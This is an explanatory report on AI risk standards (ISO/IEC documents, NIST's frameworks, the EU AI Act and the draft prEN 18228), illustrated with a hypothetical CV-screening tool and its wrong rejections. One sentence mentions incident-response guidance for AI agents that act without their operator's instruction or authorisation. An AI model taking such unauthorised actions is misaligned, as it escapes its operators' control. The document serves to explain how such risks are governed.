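# Standards and best-practice definitions for evaluating, monitoring and mitigating AI risk in industry

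## What AI risk standards are and who writes them

An AI risk standard is a document that sets out how an organisation should find, measure and reduce the harm its AI systems could cause. Strictly, a standard is a document that the members of a recognised body have agreed on, with requirements or guidance for repeated use. People in business also use the word for government frameworks, industry codes and consultancies' guides. A firm that says it "follows the standards" on AI risk may therefore have passed an outside audit, or someone there may only have read a guide.

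Most AI standards describe what a careful organisation does. Few set numerical limits, as standards for older technologies often do when, for example, they give an inspector a limit to compare with the measured resistance of a kettle's insulation. This is partly because the same AI model can serve many purposes and partly because experts disagree about how to measure qualities such as fairness. Anyone who relies on a description of careful practice needs to know whether an outsider could check a firm against it.

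### A recruitment tool

In a hypothetical case, a vendor licenses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text, and uses it to build a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant. An employer buys the tool and uses it to screen 20,000 applicants a month, and its recruiters read only the applications that score above a cut-off. In the standards' vocabulary, the vendor is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

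A hiring tool that uses a language model to score CVs may mark down people with career gaps, who are more often women, or misread foreign qualifications. The model's developer may release an update that shifts every score by a few points without anyone at the employer noticing. The employer can't inspect the model, the tool's vendor never sees whom the employer hires, and the developer may not know that the model is used to read CVs.

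### Who writes the documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as ANSI in the United States and DIN in Germany. ISO and IEC share a committee for information technology, and one of its subcommittees, SC 42, has written their AI standards since 2017. The national bodies send experts to draft each standard. The drafters must reach consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition rather than unanimity, before the national bodies vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Broadening a definition is an easy way to end opposition to it, which probably accounts for some of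 the loose wording in the AI documents.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (which covers electrical standards), set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. They report that it has drawn the widest participation yet in European AI standardisation, including industry, small firms, academics and NGOs. But taking part requires years of meetings, which a large company can fund more easily than a charity can.

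In the United States the main author is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Department of Commerce and has no power to fine anyone. Its AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Federal documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI since autumn 2026. Under its earlier name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the centre drafted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), guidelines on how developers can keep people from misusing powerful general-purpose models. It later wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). That document contains ten voluntary practices, in five stages from preparation to reporting, for when an AI agent does something its operator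 neither instructed nor authorised. In November 2026 the centre also invited comments on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system, known as uplift.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote these recent documents mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say only that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, so the documents offer little to an employer using a CV tool.

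The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also writes standards. Individuals and companies take part directly instead of through national delegations. The IEEE 7000 standard (2021) sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. Industry groups publish guidance for their own members. Of these groups, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is closest to the makers of the largest models. Consultancies such as Deloitte and KPMG also publish good-practice guides, without an outside vote, and sell services that readers of the guides are likely to need.

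### Kinds of document, and the words "shall" and "should"

For an auditor, the kind of document matters more than who wrote it. A vocabulary defines terms but imposes no duties. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) is a vocabulary for AI in general, and other bodies borrow from it. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from ISO/IEC 22989 and from a recommendation by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that can generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. The CV tool fits this definition. Other vocabularies are narrower. In November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, intended to provide a common language for later security standards, and invited comments until 18 December.

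A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is the one for AI. An auditor applying it to an employer that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants checks for a policy, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews, but not how well the tool ranks applicants. That falls under a product standard, which sets requirements for the product itself. Process standards fall between the two and cover one defined activity, such as designing a system or managing a product's risks.

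Another kind of standard, the test method, specifies how to measure a property so that two laboratories testing the same system get comparable results. It often sets no pass mark. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), for example, covers the performance of classifiers, which are systems that sort cases into categories. The vendor could use it to report how often the tool rejects applicants whom experienced recruiters would have passed, but would still have to decide whether, say, 8% is too many.

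Voluntary frameworks and company guides are the loosest kinds of AI risk standard. A framework sets out the whole subject for any organisation that chooses to use it, and a company guide describes what one firm recommends or does itself.

ISO and IEC drafting rules give "shall" and "should" fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation, which it can skip and still conform. For example, if a standard said that a deployer shall record every complaint and should analyse complaints by age group, a deployer that recorded every complaint but never analysed them by age would conform. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), on managing AI risk, contains only guidance, so a certification body can't certify an organisation against it.

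Neither word has legal force by itself. A firm has to meet a standard's "shall" requirements only if it chooses to claim conformity, signs a contract that demands conformity, or falls under a law that refers to the standard.

### What makes a definition auditable

An auditor compares evidence with requirements, the audit criteria, and reaches a verdict. For a definition to support a verdict, it has to supply five things:

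1. A stated object: the system and version, the process or the organisation under audit.
2. A measurable property of that object. Yes-or-no properties count, such as whether a signed record exists.
3. A procedure for measuring the property, including the data and the timing.
4. A pass condition that someone fixes before the result is in.
5. Evidence that the firm can keep and that the auditor can examine later.

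Suppose the contract between employer and vendor contains the sentence "the tool shall be free of bias". The word "shall" marks it as a requirement, but an auditor can't check it because it doesn't specify which version of the tool to test, which groups to check for bias against, how much data to use and from which months, or how large a difference is too large.

Suppose instead that the contract requires the employer to calculate the share of female applicants whose scores clear the cut-off each month and divide it by the same share for men. The ratio must be at least 0.80, a threshold taken from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US agencies have used in hiring discrimination cases since 1978. The employer must also keep the scores, the cut-off and the tool's version number for two years, so any auditor with the files would get the same result. In March, 9,000 women and 11,000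 men apply, and 1,800 of the women (20%) and 2,640 of the men (24%) clear the cut-off. Dividing 0.20 by 0.24 gives 0.83, so the tool passes. In April, the same numbers of women and men apply and the men's rate is unchanged, but the model company has updated its model and only 1,620 women (18%) clear the cut-off. The ratio falls to 0.75, so the tool fails.

A definition can meet all five conditions and still be poor. The ratio does not cover age or disability, and it does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a tool that scored CVs at random would pass nearly every month.

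Definitions are easiest to audit when they cover a process, but a firm can follow the process and still use a bad tool. If an employer must review the tool's results every quarter and keep signed minutes, an auditor can quickly confirm that it did so, even if every review found that the tool performed badly. Many documents also let the firm set the pass condition. The auditor can then hold the firm to the number it chose, but this is a weaker check because nothing stops the firm from choosing a number as low as 0.50.

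### The NIST framework, version 1.0 and the draft of 2.0

The best-known voluntary framework is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which the agency wrote at the direction of Congress under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's timeline of the work (2021) begins with a request for information in July 2021, followed by a concept paper in December, two drafts with workshops in March and October 2022, and the final version in January 2023. More than 240 organisations contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page.

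Part 1 covers how to think about AI risk and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system works reliably, is safe, withstands attacks, protects privacy and is fair, which includes managing harmful biases. People can see how it reaches its outputs and understand them, and someone is accountable for it. Part 2, the "Core", divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions named Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

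Govern sets out, for the whole organisation, who answers for AI risk, which policies apply and how the firm deals with third-party software. At the employer, the head of recruitment might sign off each new version of the tool. Map concerns one system in its setting. The employer writes down what the tool is for, who could suffer from its errors and what the employer knows about the underlying model. Under Measure, it tests and tracks the risks it has mapped, for instance by comparing the tool's scores with experienced recruiters' judgement of the same 500 CVs. Under Manage, it decides which risks to treat first, how to treat them and when to switch the tool off. NIST applies Govern to every stage of a firm's risk work, and the other three to particular systems at particular points in their life cycles.

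The functions are divided into categories and then 72 subcategories, which NIST words as outcomes, without "shall" or "should". One subcategory under Measure is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias, as identified under Map, and documented the results. This outcome specifies two of the five conditions, the object (the AI system) and the evidence (documented results). It leaves the property to whatever the firm wrote down under Map, and it gives no procedure or pass condition. An employer that found a ratio of 0.40 and documented it would achieve this outcome, though it would still have to account for the ratio under Manage.

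NIST left these gaps deliberately because it wanted the framework to be voluntary, favour no sector and suit organisations of all sizes. A pass mark designed for a CV tool would be useless to the operator of a power grid. The drawback is that no certification body can certify a firm against the framework, and NIST runs no scheme for doing so.

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment, to succeed version 1.0. Its emblem shows the same four functions, so the basic structure has probably not changed. The contents under each function may still differ, so a firm that has matched its procedures to the 72 subcategories of version 1.0 will have to compare the two versions line by line.

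The framework has been expected to change since July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The effect on the recruitment tool depends largely on how NIST interprets the item on diversity, equity and inclusion. Fairness is the characteristic that bears most directly on screening applicants, and the instruction mentions neither fairness nor bias by name. Any draft may also change before it is final, since version 1.0 went through a second draft and took about ten months from first draft to final text. A contract that refers to "the NIST framework" should state which version it means.

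### Harmonised standards and the EU AI Act

The European Union has tied standards to a law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, whose providers must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Annex III lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, so the vendor's tool falls under these duties.

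The EU AI Act sets out duties in general terms. For example, it requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Legislators left the detail to harmonised standards, which European bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission assesses each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the parts of the Act the standard covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary. Following the standard is voluntary. A provider can prove by other means that it meets the Act, but it then has to make the whole case itself, with less certainty about the result.

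All this depends on the standards existing. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by 30 April 2025. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act when the request was made and settled the final text only in 2024, so JTC 21 spent its first year on the job drafting standards for a law that was still changing. It also couldn't simply adopt the ISO/IEC documents, because those deal largely with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Agreement among so many participants takes time too, and CEN and CENELEC say they have a duty to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness, transparency and consensus.

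By October 2025 the delay was so serious that the technical boards of both bodies made exceptions to their usual procedure. Normally the experts in a working group finish a draft, and the national members vote and comment on it in a public stage called the Enquiry. The drafters then deal with the comments, and the members hold a Formal Vote on the result. At their meeting of 14–16 October the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work, who would finish the six most delayed drafts before showing them to the working groups for final comments. The boards also allowed drafts to skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry went well. They aimed to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. The draft of EN 18286, on quality management systems, was among the first due for an Enquiry.

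Skipping the vote saves time, but JTC 21 then defers comments from the Enquiry to the next version, which it starts work on immediately after publication. A first edition can therefore be published with known objections unresolved, and firms that build their procedures on it can expect the audit criteria to change. CEN and CENELEC call the package exceptional and temporary, and they kept the Enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders, so outsiders can still see the faults.

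The standards were not due until the fourth quarter of 2026, but the AI Act's high-risk duties were set to apply from 2 August. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, and the resulting law, commonly known as the AI Omnibus, postponed those duties. The law firm Cooley identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the postponement is meant to allow time to put technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement starts.

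Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the fields concerned. High-risk AI inside products that EU law already regulates has until 2 August 2028. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also tells firms to expect the duties in 2027 or 2028. The recruitment vendor has therefore gained sixteen months, but the duties will apply in December 2027 even if no standard has been cited in the Official Journal by then.

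### The main documents

Of the documents below, only the AI Act binds anyone by its own force, and only ISO/IEC 42001 has an established trade in certificates.

| Document | Body | Date | Kind | Binding? | Certifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO and IEC | 2022 | Vocabulary | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | ISO and IEC | 2022 | Test method | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC | 2023 | Guidance on risk management | No | No |
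| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | 2023 | Management system standard | Only by contract | Yes |
| IEEE 7000 | IEEE | 2021 | Process standard | Only by contract | A firm can claim conformity |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | January 2023 | Voluntary framework | No | No |
| SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | NIST | December 2026 | Draft framework | No | No |
| Managing Misuse Risk | U.S. AI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Draft guidelines | No | No |
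| Key Practices for incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Voluntary guidance | No | No |
| Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift | NIST | November 2026 | Draft guidance on evaluation | No | No |
| AI Act | European Union | 2024, amended 2026 | Law | Yes | Has its own conformity assessment |
| prEN 18228, risk management | CEN and CENELEC | Draft | Process standard for the AI Act | No, but gives a presumption of conformity once cited | Meant to support conformity assessment |
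| EN 18286, quality management | CEN and CENELEC | Enquiry announced October 2025 | Management system standard for the AI Act | No, but gives a presumption of conformity once cited | Meant to support conformity assessment |

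## What "risk" means in each standard

"Risk" has three different meanings in the main documents on managing AI risk. An employer using one definition can record its recruitment tool as a minor risk while a regulator using another finds that the same tool harms dozens of people a month, even if both calculate correctly.

### Three definitions

ISO 31000 (2018), ISO's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be good, bad or both. An objective can be anything the organisation is trying to achieve, such as profit, staff safety or obeying the law. An employer that expects the CV tool to save 1,000 hours a month, but knows it could save 800 or 1,200, faces risk in both directions.

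ISO/IEC 23894 uses this definition and adapts the rest of ISO 31000 to AI. A catalogue entry for its European edition, iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2024), describes it as guidance for building risk management into AI work, which any organisation can fit to its own context. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk only as "effect of uncertainty", because ISO uses common wording across its management system standards. This definition leaves out objectives, but the standard's requirements say that a firm must identify the risks that help or hinder it in reaching its AI objectives.

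Product safety has a different definition. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), a guide for drafters of safety standards, defines risk by combining how probable harm is with how severe it would be. The EU AI Act uses the same definition in Article 3(2), as does prEN 18228, the draft European standard on AI risk management. This definition covers only harm, not good outcomes. It doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity, so a firm may multiply two numbers or look up a colour on a grid.

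Version 1.0 of NIST's framework defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. NIST uses "event" where Guide 51 uses "harm", and it allows for positive consequences, an idea adapted from ISO 31000. For negative consequences, its definition is close to the product-safety one.

| Document | Risk is | Whose loss counts | Can it be positive? | What the firm assesses |
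|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | The organisation's, and that of anyone its objectives cover | Yes | The organisation's activities |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The effect of uncertainty | The organisation's, individuals' and societies' | Yes | Its AI systems and how it manages them |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Probability of harm combined with severity | People's | No | A system in a listed use or a regulated product |
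| prEN 18228 | Probability of harm combined with severity | People's | No | A system, for its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse |
| NIST framework 1.0 | An event's probability and the size of its consequences | People's, organisations' and ecosystems' | Yes | A system in its setting |

### Risk to whom

Suppose the recruitment tool wrongly rejects 80 of the 20,000 people who apply each month (0.4%), meaning that experienced recruiters would have passed them. If 1% of those 80 bring a claim and each claim costs the employer £20,000, the employer can expect 0.8 claims a month, at a cost of £16,000. That is a small business risk for a company large enough to attract 20,000 applications a month, but the harm to 80 people every month is a substantial risk for applicants.

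The employer's expected loss of £16,000 also depends on how many rejected applicants realise that software screened them. If fewer do, and only half as many claim, the expected loss falls to £8,000, even though the tool still wrongly rejects 80 people.

Gains can reduce the business risk further. If the tool saves recruiters three minutes on each of 20,000 CVs, it saves 1,000 hours, worth £25,000 at £25 an hour. In purely financial terms, the employer is then £9,000 a month better off with the tool, even after the cost of its errors. Under the product-safety definition, the saving does not change the risk, because each applicant still has a 1 in 250 chance of being wrongly rejected.

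Under ISO 31000, the employer chooses its own objectives, and they need not be financial. If the employer adopts "we do not turn away qualified applicants" as an objective, the 80 rejections become a deviation from it and belong in the risk register.

### Risk of what

A firm can assess the risk of a model, a system built on the model or one use of that system, and the results will differ. The language model in the example can also write emails and computer code, so its developer has to consider fraud and hacking, which hardly concern the vendor of the CV-reading tool. If an employer used that tool only to pick out extra candidates for interview, and never to reject anyone, it would do far less harm.

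The size of the risk also depends on how many customers use the system. An employer that assesses only its own use finds 80 wrong rejections a month, but the vendor's system produces 4,000 a month if it has fifty customers of that size.

prEN 18228 applies to the system, for its intended purpose and for misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. The intended purpose includes whatever the provider puts in its sales material, so if the vendor's brochure recommends the tool for choosing whom to promote, the vendor has to analyse the risks of promotion decisions as well. Misuse need not be deliberate. A recruiter who treats the score as a measure of how well someone will do the job, when the vendor meant it only for sorting applications, is misusing the tool without knowing it.

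European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. By then, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for such models. It points their developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The developer of the language model therefore has no harmonised standard on risk to follow, although many of the faults in the vendor's tool may start in that model.

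### The European draft, prEN 18228

The letters "prEN" mark a European standard that is still a draft. Under the original proposal, which the British standards body BSI put online, the standard would mirror at least Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, and fill any gaps left by ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894. Work began on 9 April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN. That year JTC 21 rejected joint development with ISO and IEC for two standards that the Act calls for, including the one on risk, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation.

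CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft standard for providers of any size. It sets out a process for finding hazards, estimating and controlling the risks, and checking that the controls work, throughout an AI system's life. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

That exclusion separates the European draft, prEN 18228, from ISO 31000. Under ISO 31000, an organisation measures risk against its own objectives, so it must have objectives before it can measure risk. Under the European draft, the provider measures harm to people, whatever the provider's objectives, so the analysis leaves out the employer's £16,000. A vendor can't turn an ISO 31000 risk register into a prEN 18228 file by relabelling the columns, because the register may rank risks by cost to the vendor and omit harms that cost the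 vendor nothing. The draft deals with ISO 31000 in a one-page annex.

Definitions take up about fifteen pages. The provider then has to:

- assign responsibilities, check staff competence, fix its own risk acceptability criteria and open a risk management file (clause 4);
- analyse the risks and compare them with those criteria (clauses 6 and 7);
- test the system, apply controls in a set order of preference and judge what risk remains (clauses 8 to 10);
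- review the whole process, and collect and act on information before and after the system goes on the market (clauses 11 and 12).

Annexes give examples of hazards, discuss fundamental rights and match the draft to the requirements of the AI Act. The draft incorporates only one other document into its requirements, prEN 18229-1, which it describes as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed a separate draft for each of those subjects, with prEN 18229-1 covering only logging. Unless the drafters correct the reference, providers will lack part of what they need.

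The Enquiry opened on 7 May 2026. Greece took comments until 30 June, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and Finland until 9 July, according to SFS (2026). DIN held a public enquiry on a German and English edition from 11 September to 11 November. The draft has not yet become a standard, and its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Since CEN and CENELEC may skip the Formal Vote, the published definitions could be very close to the draft's.

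Publication alone gives no presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the same pace, a risk standard published on 30 March 2027 would reach the Official Journal at the start of July, five months before the vendor's duties begin. Any delay would shorten that margin. For now, the draft carries a cover warning not to refer to it as a European Standard, and a contract that requires conformity with "EN 18228" refers to a standard that doesn't exist yet.

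### From hazard to harm

The draft's analysis has four steps. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A risk scenario is, in effect, the series of events by which the hazard reaches someone. A hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to the hazard, and harm is what they then suffer.

In the recruitment tool, the hazard might be that the model has learned to give low scores to applicants with career gaps. In the risk scenario, a woman who spent four years caring for a child applies to an employer whose recruiters read only applications above a cut-off score. She is in a hazardous situation once the tool has scored her CV and no one will correct the score. The harm occurs when the tool rejects her because of the gap.

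Splitting the chain helps with the arithmetic. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 applicants (10%) have a long career gap, and the tool wrongly rejects 4% of those because of it. The probability of harm for a random applicant is 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004. This is the same 0.4% as before, but every wrong rejection is now traced to one cause. The vendor can see that nine in ten applicants are not exposed to this hazard and that the others face a 1 in 25 chance of harm. The draft also includes a person's chance of avoiding or limiting the harm in the probability, so an easy way to request a human review would lower the figure if applicants used it.

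The drafters departed furthest from older safety standards in their definition of "harm". Guide 51 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The drafters removed damage to property and the environment, except where it can go on to affect people's health or rights, and added interference with fundamental rights. Interference means any weakening of the protection a right provides, even if it causes no material or immaterial loss and the person does not know about it. For example, reading another person's private data without consent is an interference even if it has no further consequences.

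Unlike the employer's loss, harm under this definition does not fall when fewer applicants find out, but it is harder to count. If the tool marks down all 2,000 applicants with career gaps, most of whom are women, a lawyer could argue that it interferes with each of those women's right to equal treatment, including those who scored well enough to pass. But if the tool garbles a badly formatted CV and rejects a qualified man, it is much less clear which of his fundamental rights it has interfered with. The number of people harmed could therefore be well above 80 or below it. An auditor can count wrong rejections from the employer's files, but counting interferences with rights requires a legal judgement, and two auditors may disagree.

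Severity is also open to interpretation. The draft defines it as a measure, not necessarily numerical, of a hazard's possible consequences. One vendor might rate a lost job opportunity as "minor" and another as "serious". An auditor could use the draft to argue for the higher rating, because people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood can count as a vulnerable group, and the draft gives job loss as an example of a temporary circumstance that can make someone vulnerable.

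### Impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing these effects. Under that guidance, the firm describes the system, its data, its intended uses and where people will use it. It then lists who could be affected, identifies the benefits and harms it can reasonably foresee, including those from failure and misuse, and records what it will do about them. Someone with authority approves the assessment, and the firm repeats it when the system or its use changes.

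The employer's assessment would list applicants as an affected group and record that career gaps may lower their scores. An auditor certifying the employer against ISO/IEC 42001 can check that this assessment exists and that the employer used it. The auditor can't fail the employer for ignoring ISO/IEC 42005, because it contains no "shall" requirements. Neither standard sets a threshold for deciding whether 80 wrong rejections are too many.

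Article 27 of the AI Act separately requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. A city council that screened applicants with the tool would have to carry one out, but an ordinary private employer would not. The European Commission has drafted a questionnaire for these assessments and invited comments on it in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. JTC 21 also plans a technical report on the subject, according to Portail Qualité, but technical reports don't set requirements.

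### A small harm to many people

Suppose a model update slightly lowers the scores of applicants over fifty, reducing each one's chance of reaching a recruiter by 0.2 percentage points. If 5,000 of them apply each month, about ten fewer get through, or 120 a year, and nobody can tell which applicants would have got through without the update.

An employer that measures risk by its own costs would probably find almost none, since an applicant who can't show that the update made the difference is unlikely to sue. The product-safety definition gives two answers. For one applicant, the risk is a 1 in 500 chance of losing an opportunity, which many firms' risk grids would put in the lowest band. For the group, it is the near-certain loss of ten opportunities every month. Both calculations follow the definition, which does not specify a unit. The European draft covers harm to a person or to groups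 of persons, so the vendor may do the group calculation, but an auditor would want the vendor to state beforehand whether it counts per applicant, per month or per year. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42005 both mention groups and society, so an assessment that follows either would at least list such a harm.

### A catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate

A CV tool is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the language model it uses might help someone cause one, for instance with a biological weapon. Suppose such an attack would kill a million people, and expert estimates of its yearly probability range from one in a million to one in a thousand. The expected number of deaths is then between one and 1,000 a year, and a developer could defend either figure.

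The product-safety definition works best for products like kettles and lathes, where manufacturers have decades of accident records. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. A catastrophe that has never happened is uncertain in Knight's sense. NIST acknowledges this problem in version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, warning that a risk isn't necessarily high or low just because a firm can't measure it. This is good advice, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to reach a verdict.

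The EU AI Act avoids the need for a probability estimate by tying "systemic risk" to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An auditor can check that number, but it measures the computing used in training and is only a weak indicator of how likely a disaster is.

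ISO 31000 is better in one respect, because it lets a firm record an effect of uncertainty without quantifying it. Its weakness is that a firm can understate the size of a loss by counting only its own. A company worth £50 million can lose at most £50 million, even if its product does £50 billion of damage. At a probability of one in a thousand, the company's own expected loss is £50,000 and everyone else's is close to £50 million. A board that looks only at the company's finances would spend far too little on prevention.

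### The case for the organisational definition

ISO 31000 also has advantages that these examples don't show. One is that its definition lets an employer compare the tool with the alternative. Suppose that recruiters who read all 20,000 CVs would get tired and wrongly reject 0.6% of applicants, or 120 a month. Withdrawing the tool would then harm 40 more people a month than keeping it. An employer that asks how uncertainty affects its objectives has a reason to consider both options, while the product-safety definition covers only the harm that the tool does.

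The definition also fits the way companies make decisions. The money to fix the tool comes out of the same budget as fire doors and cybersecurity, and a board that sees all its risks in one register can compare them. If the harm to applicants is recorded in a separate technical file, the people who control the budget may never read it. Deployers can use the definition too. prEN 18228 is written for providers, so the employer, which chooses the cut-off and decides whether a person reads the rejected CVs, would find little in it about its own duties.

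ISO 31000 allows a firm to make people's rights an objective, and ISO/IEC 42001 already requires firms to consider individuals and societies, so the definition doesn't exclude harm to the public. Auditors still face the problem that two employers with the same tool and the same 80 wrong rejections can correctly report different levels of risk because they have set different objectives.

For that reason, the product-safety definition is the better basis for a claim about a tool, and the organisational definition is better for deciding how a company spends its money. An employer can keep both figures, the 80 people and the £16,000, as long as it doesn't use the second in place of the first. Contracts also need to distinguish the two, because if the employer's contract says only that the tool must be "low risk", the vendor can cite the £16,000 and a rejected applicant's lawyer can cite the 80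 people.

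## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Even if the vendor and the employer agree to count wrongly rejected applicants and ignore the cost of claims, they have to decide how many wrong rejections are too many. The tool wrongly rejects 80 of 20,000 applicants a month, or 0.4%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, says no major framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify that a system stays within that limit. Most documents tell the firm to set the limit itself.

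### Appetite, tolerance, criteria and residual risk

ISO Guide 73 (2009), a vocabulary of risk management, defines risk appetite as the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or keep. Risk tolerance is the organisation's readiness to bear the risk left after treatment in order to reach its objectives. An employer that tries out five new hiring tools a year has a large appetite for the risk they bring. Its tolerance is its readiness to lose a few good applicants in order to fill its posts on time.

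Both terms describe an organisation's willingness to take risks, and an auditor can't test that. Risk acceptability criteria turn it into rules, set in advance, for deciding whether a risk can be left as it is. For example, a rule might require that the tool wrongly reject at most 0.5% of applicants in any month.

A firm applies its criteria to residual risk, the risk left after mitigation. Suppose the tool still wrongly rejects 30 applicants a month because of career gaps, 30 because it misreads foreign qualifications and 20 because it garbles badly formatted CVs. These are 0.15%, 0.15% and 0.10% of all applicants, so each hazard passes if the vendor allows 0.2% per hazard. The overall residual risk, from all hazards together, is 0.4%, and it needs its own limit. Otherwise a vendor could make any hazard pass by splitting it into narrower ones, such as career gaps for childcare and career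 gaps for illness.

Under Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The wording leaves open who judges this. In practice the provider does, because the Act's deliberately open-ended rules make providers responsible for judging the level of risk, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out.

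### Criteria without levels in prEN 18228

The draft European standard on AI risk management requires each provider to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. The draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to its iTeh Standards catalogue entry. Clause 4.4 covers general requirements for the criteria, a process for establishing and updating criteria for residual risk, and a separate process for the overall residual risk. Clause 4.2.2 places the policy behind the criteria under management responsibilities, so an auditor can ask the vendor's directors, as well as its engineers, where the 0.5% came from.

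The draft defines objective evidence loosely, as data supporting the existence or truth of something, which a firm can obtain by observation, measurement or testing. Annex D has one page on such evidence for the criteria. The vendor might cite a study in which tired recruiters wrongly rejected 0.6% of applicants, and set its limit just below that, at 0.5%. But a limit of 5% is just as measurable, and a vendor could probably find data to support it too.

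The draft uses the product-safety definition of acceptable risk, which is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. It uses "tolerable risk" to mean the same thing, although Guide 73 uses "tolerance" for an organisation's own readiness to bear risk. The vendor sets the number for acceptable risk, even though the definition refers to society's values.

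The draft offers some ways to connect the two. It describes consultation as a useful way for a provider to consider different views when defining its criteria, and it lists charities, advocacy groups and independent experts among those who can speak for the people affected. The vendor could ask a trade union and a disability charity whether wrongly rejecting 1 in 200 applicants is tolerable. The vendor also has to take account of the state of the art, meaning generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research. It would struggle to show that it had done this if it allowed ten times as many errors as its competitors.

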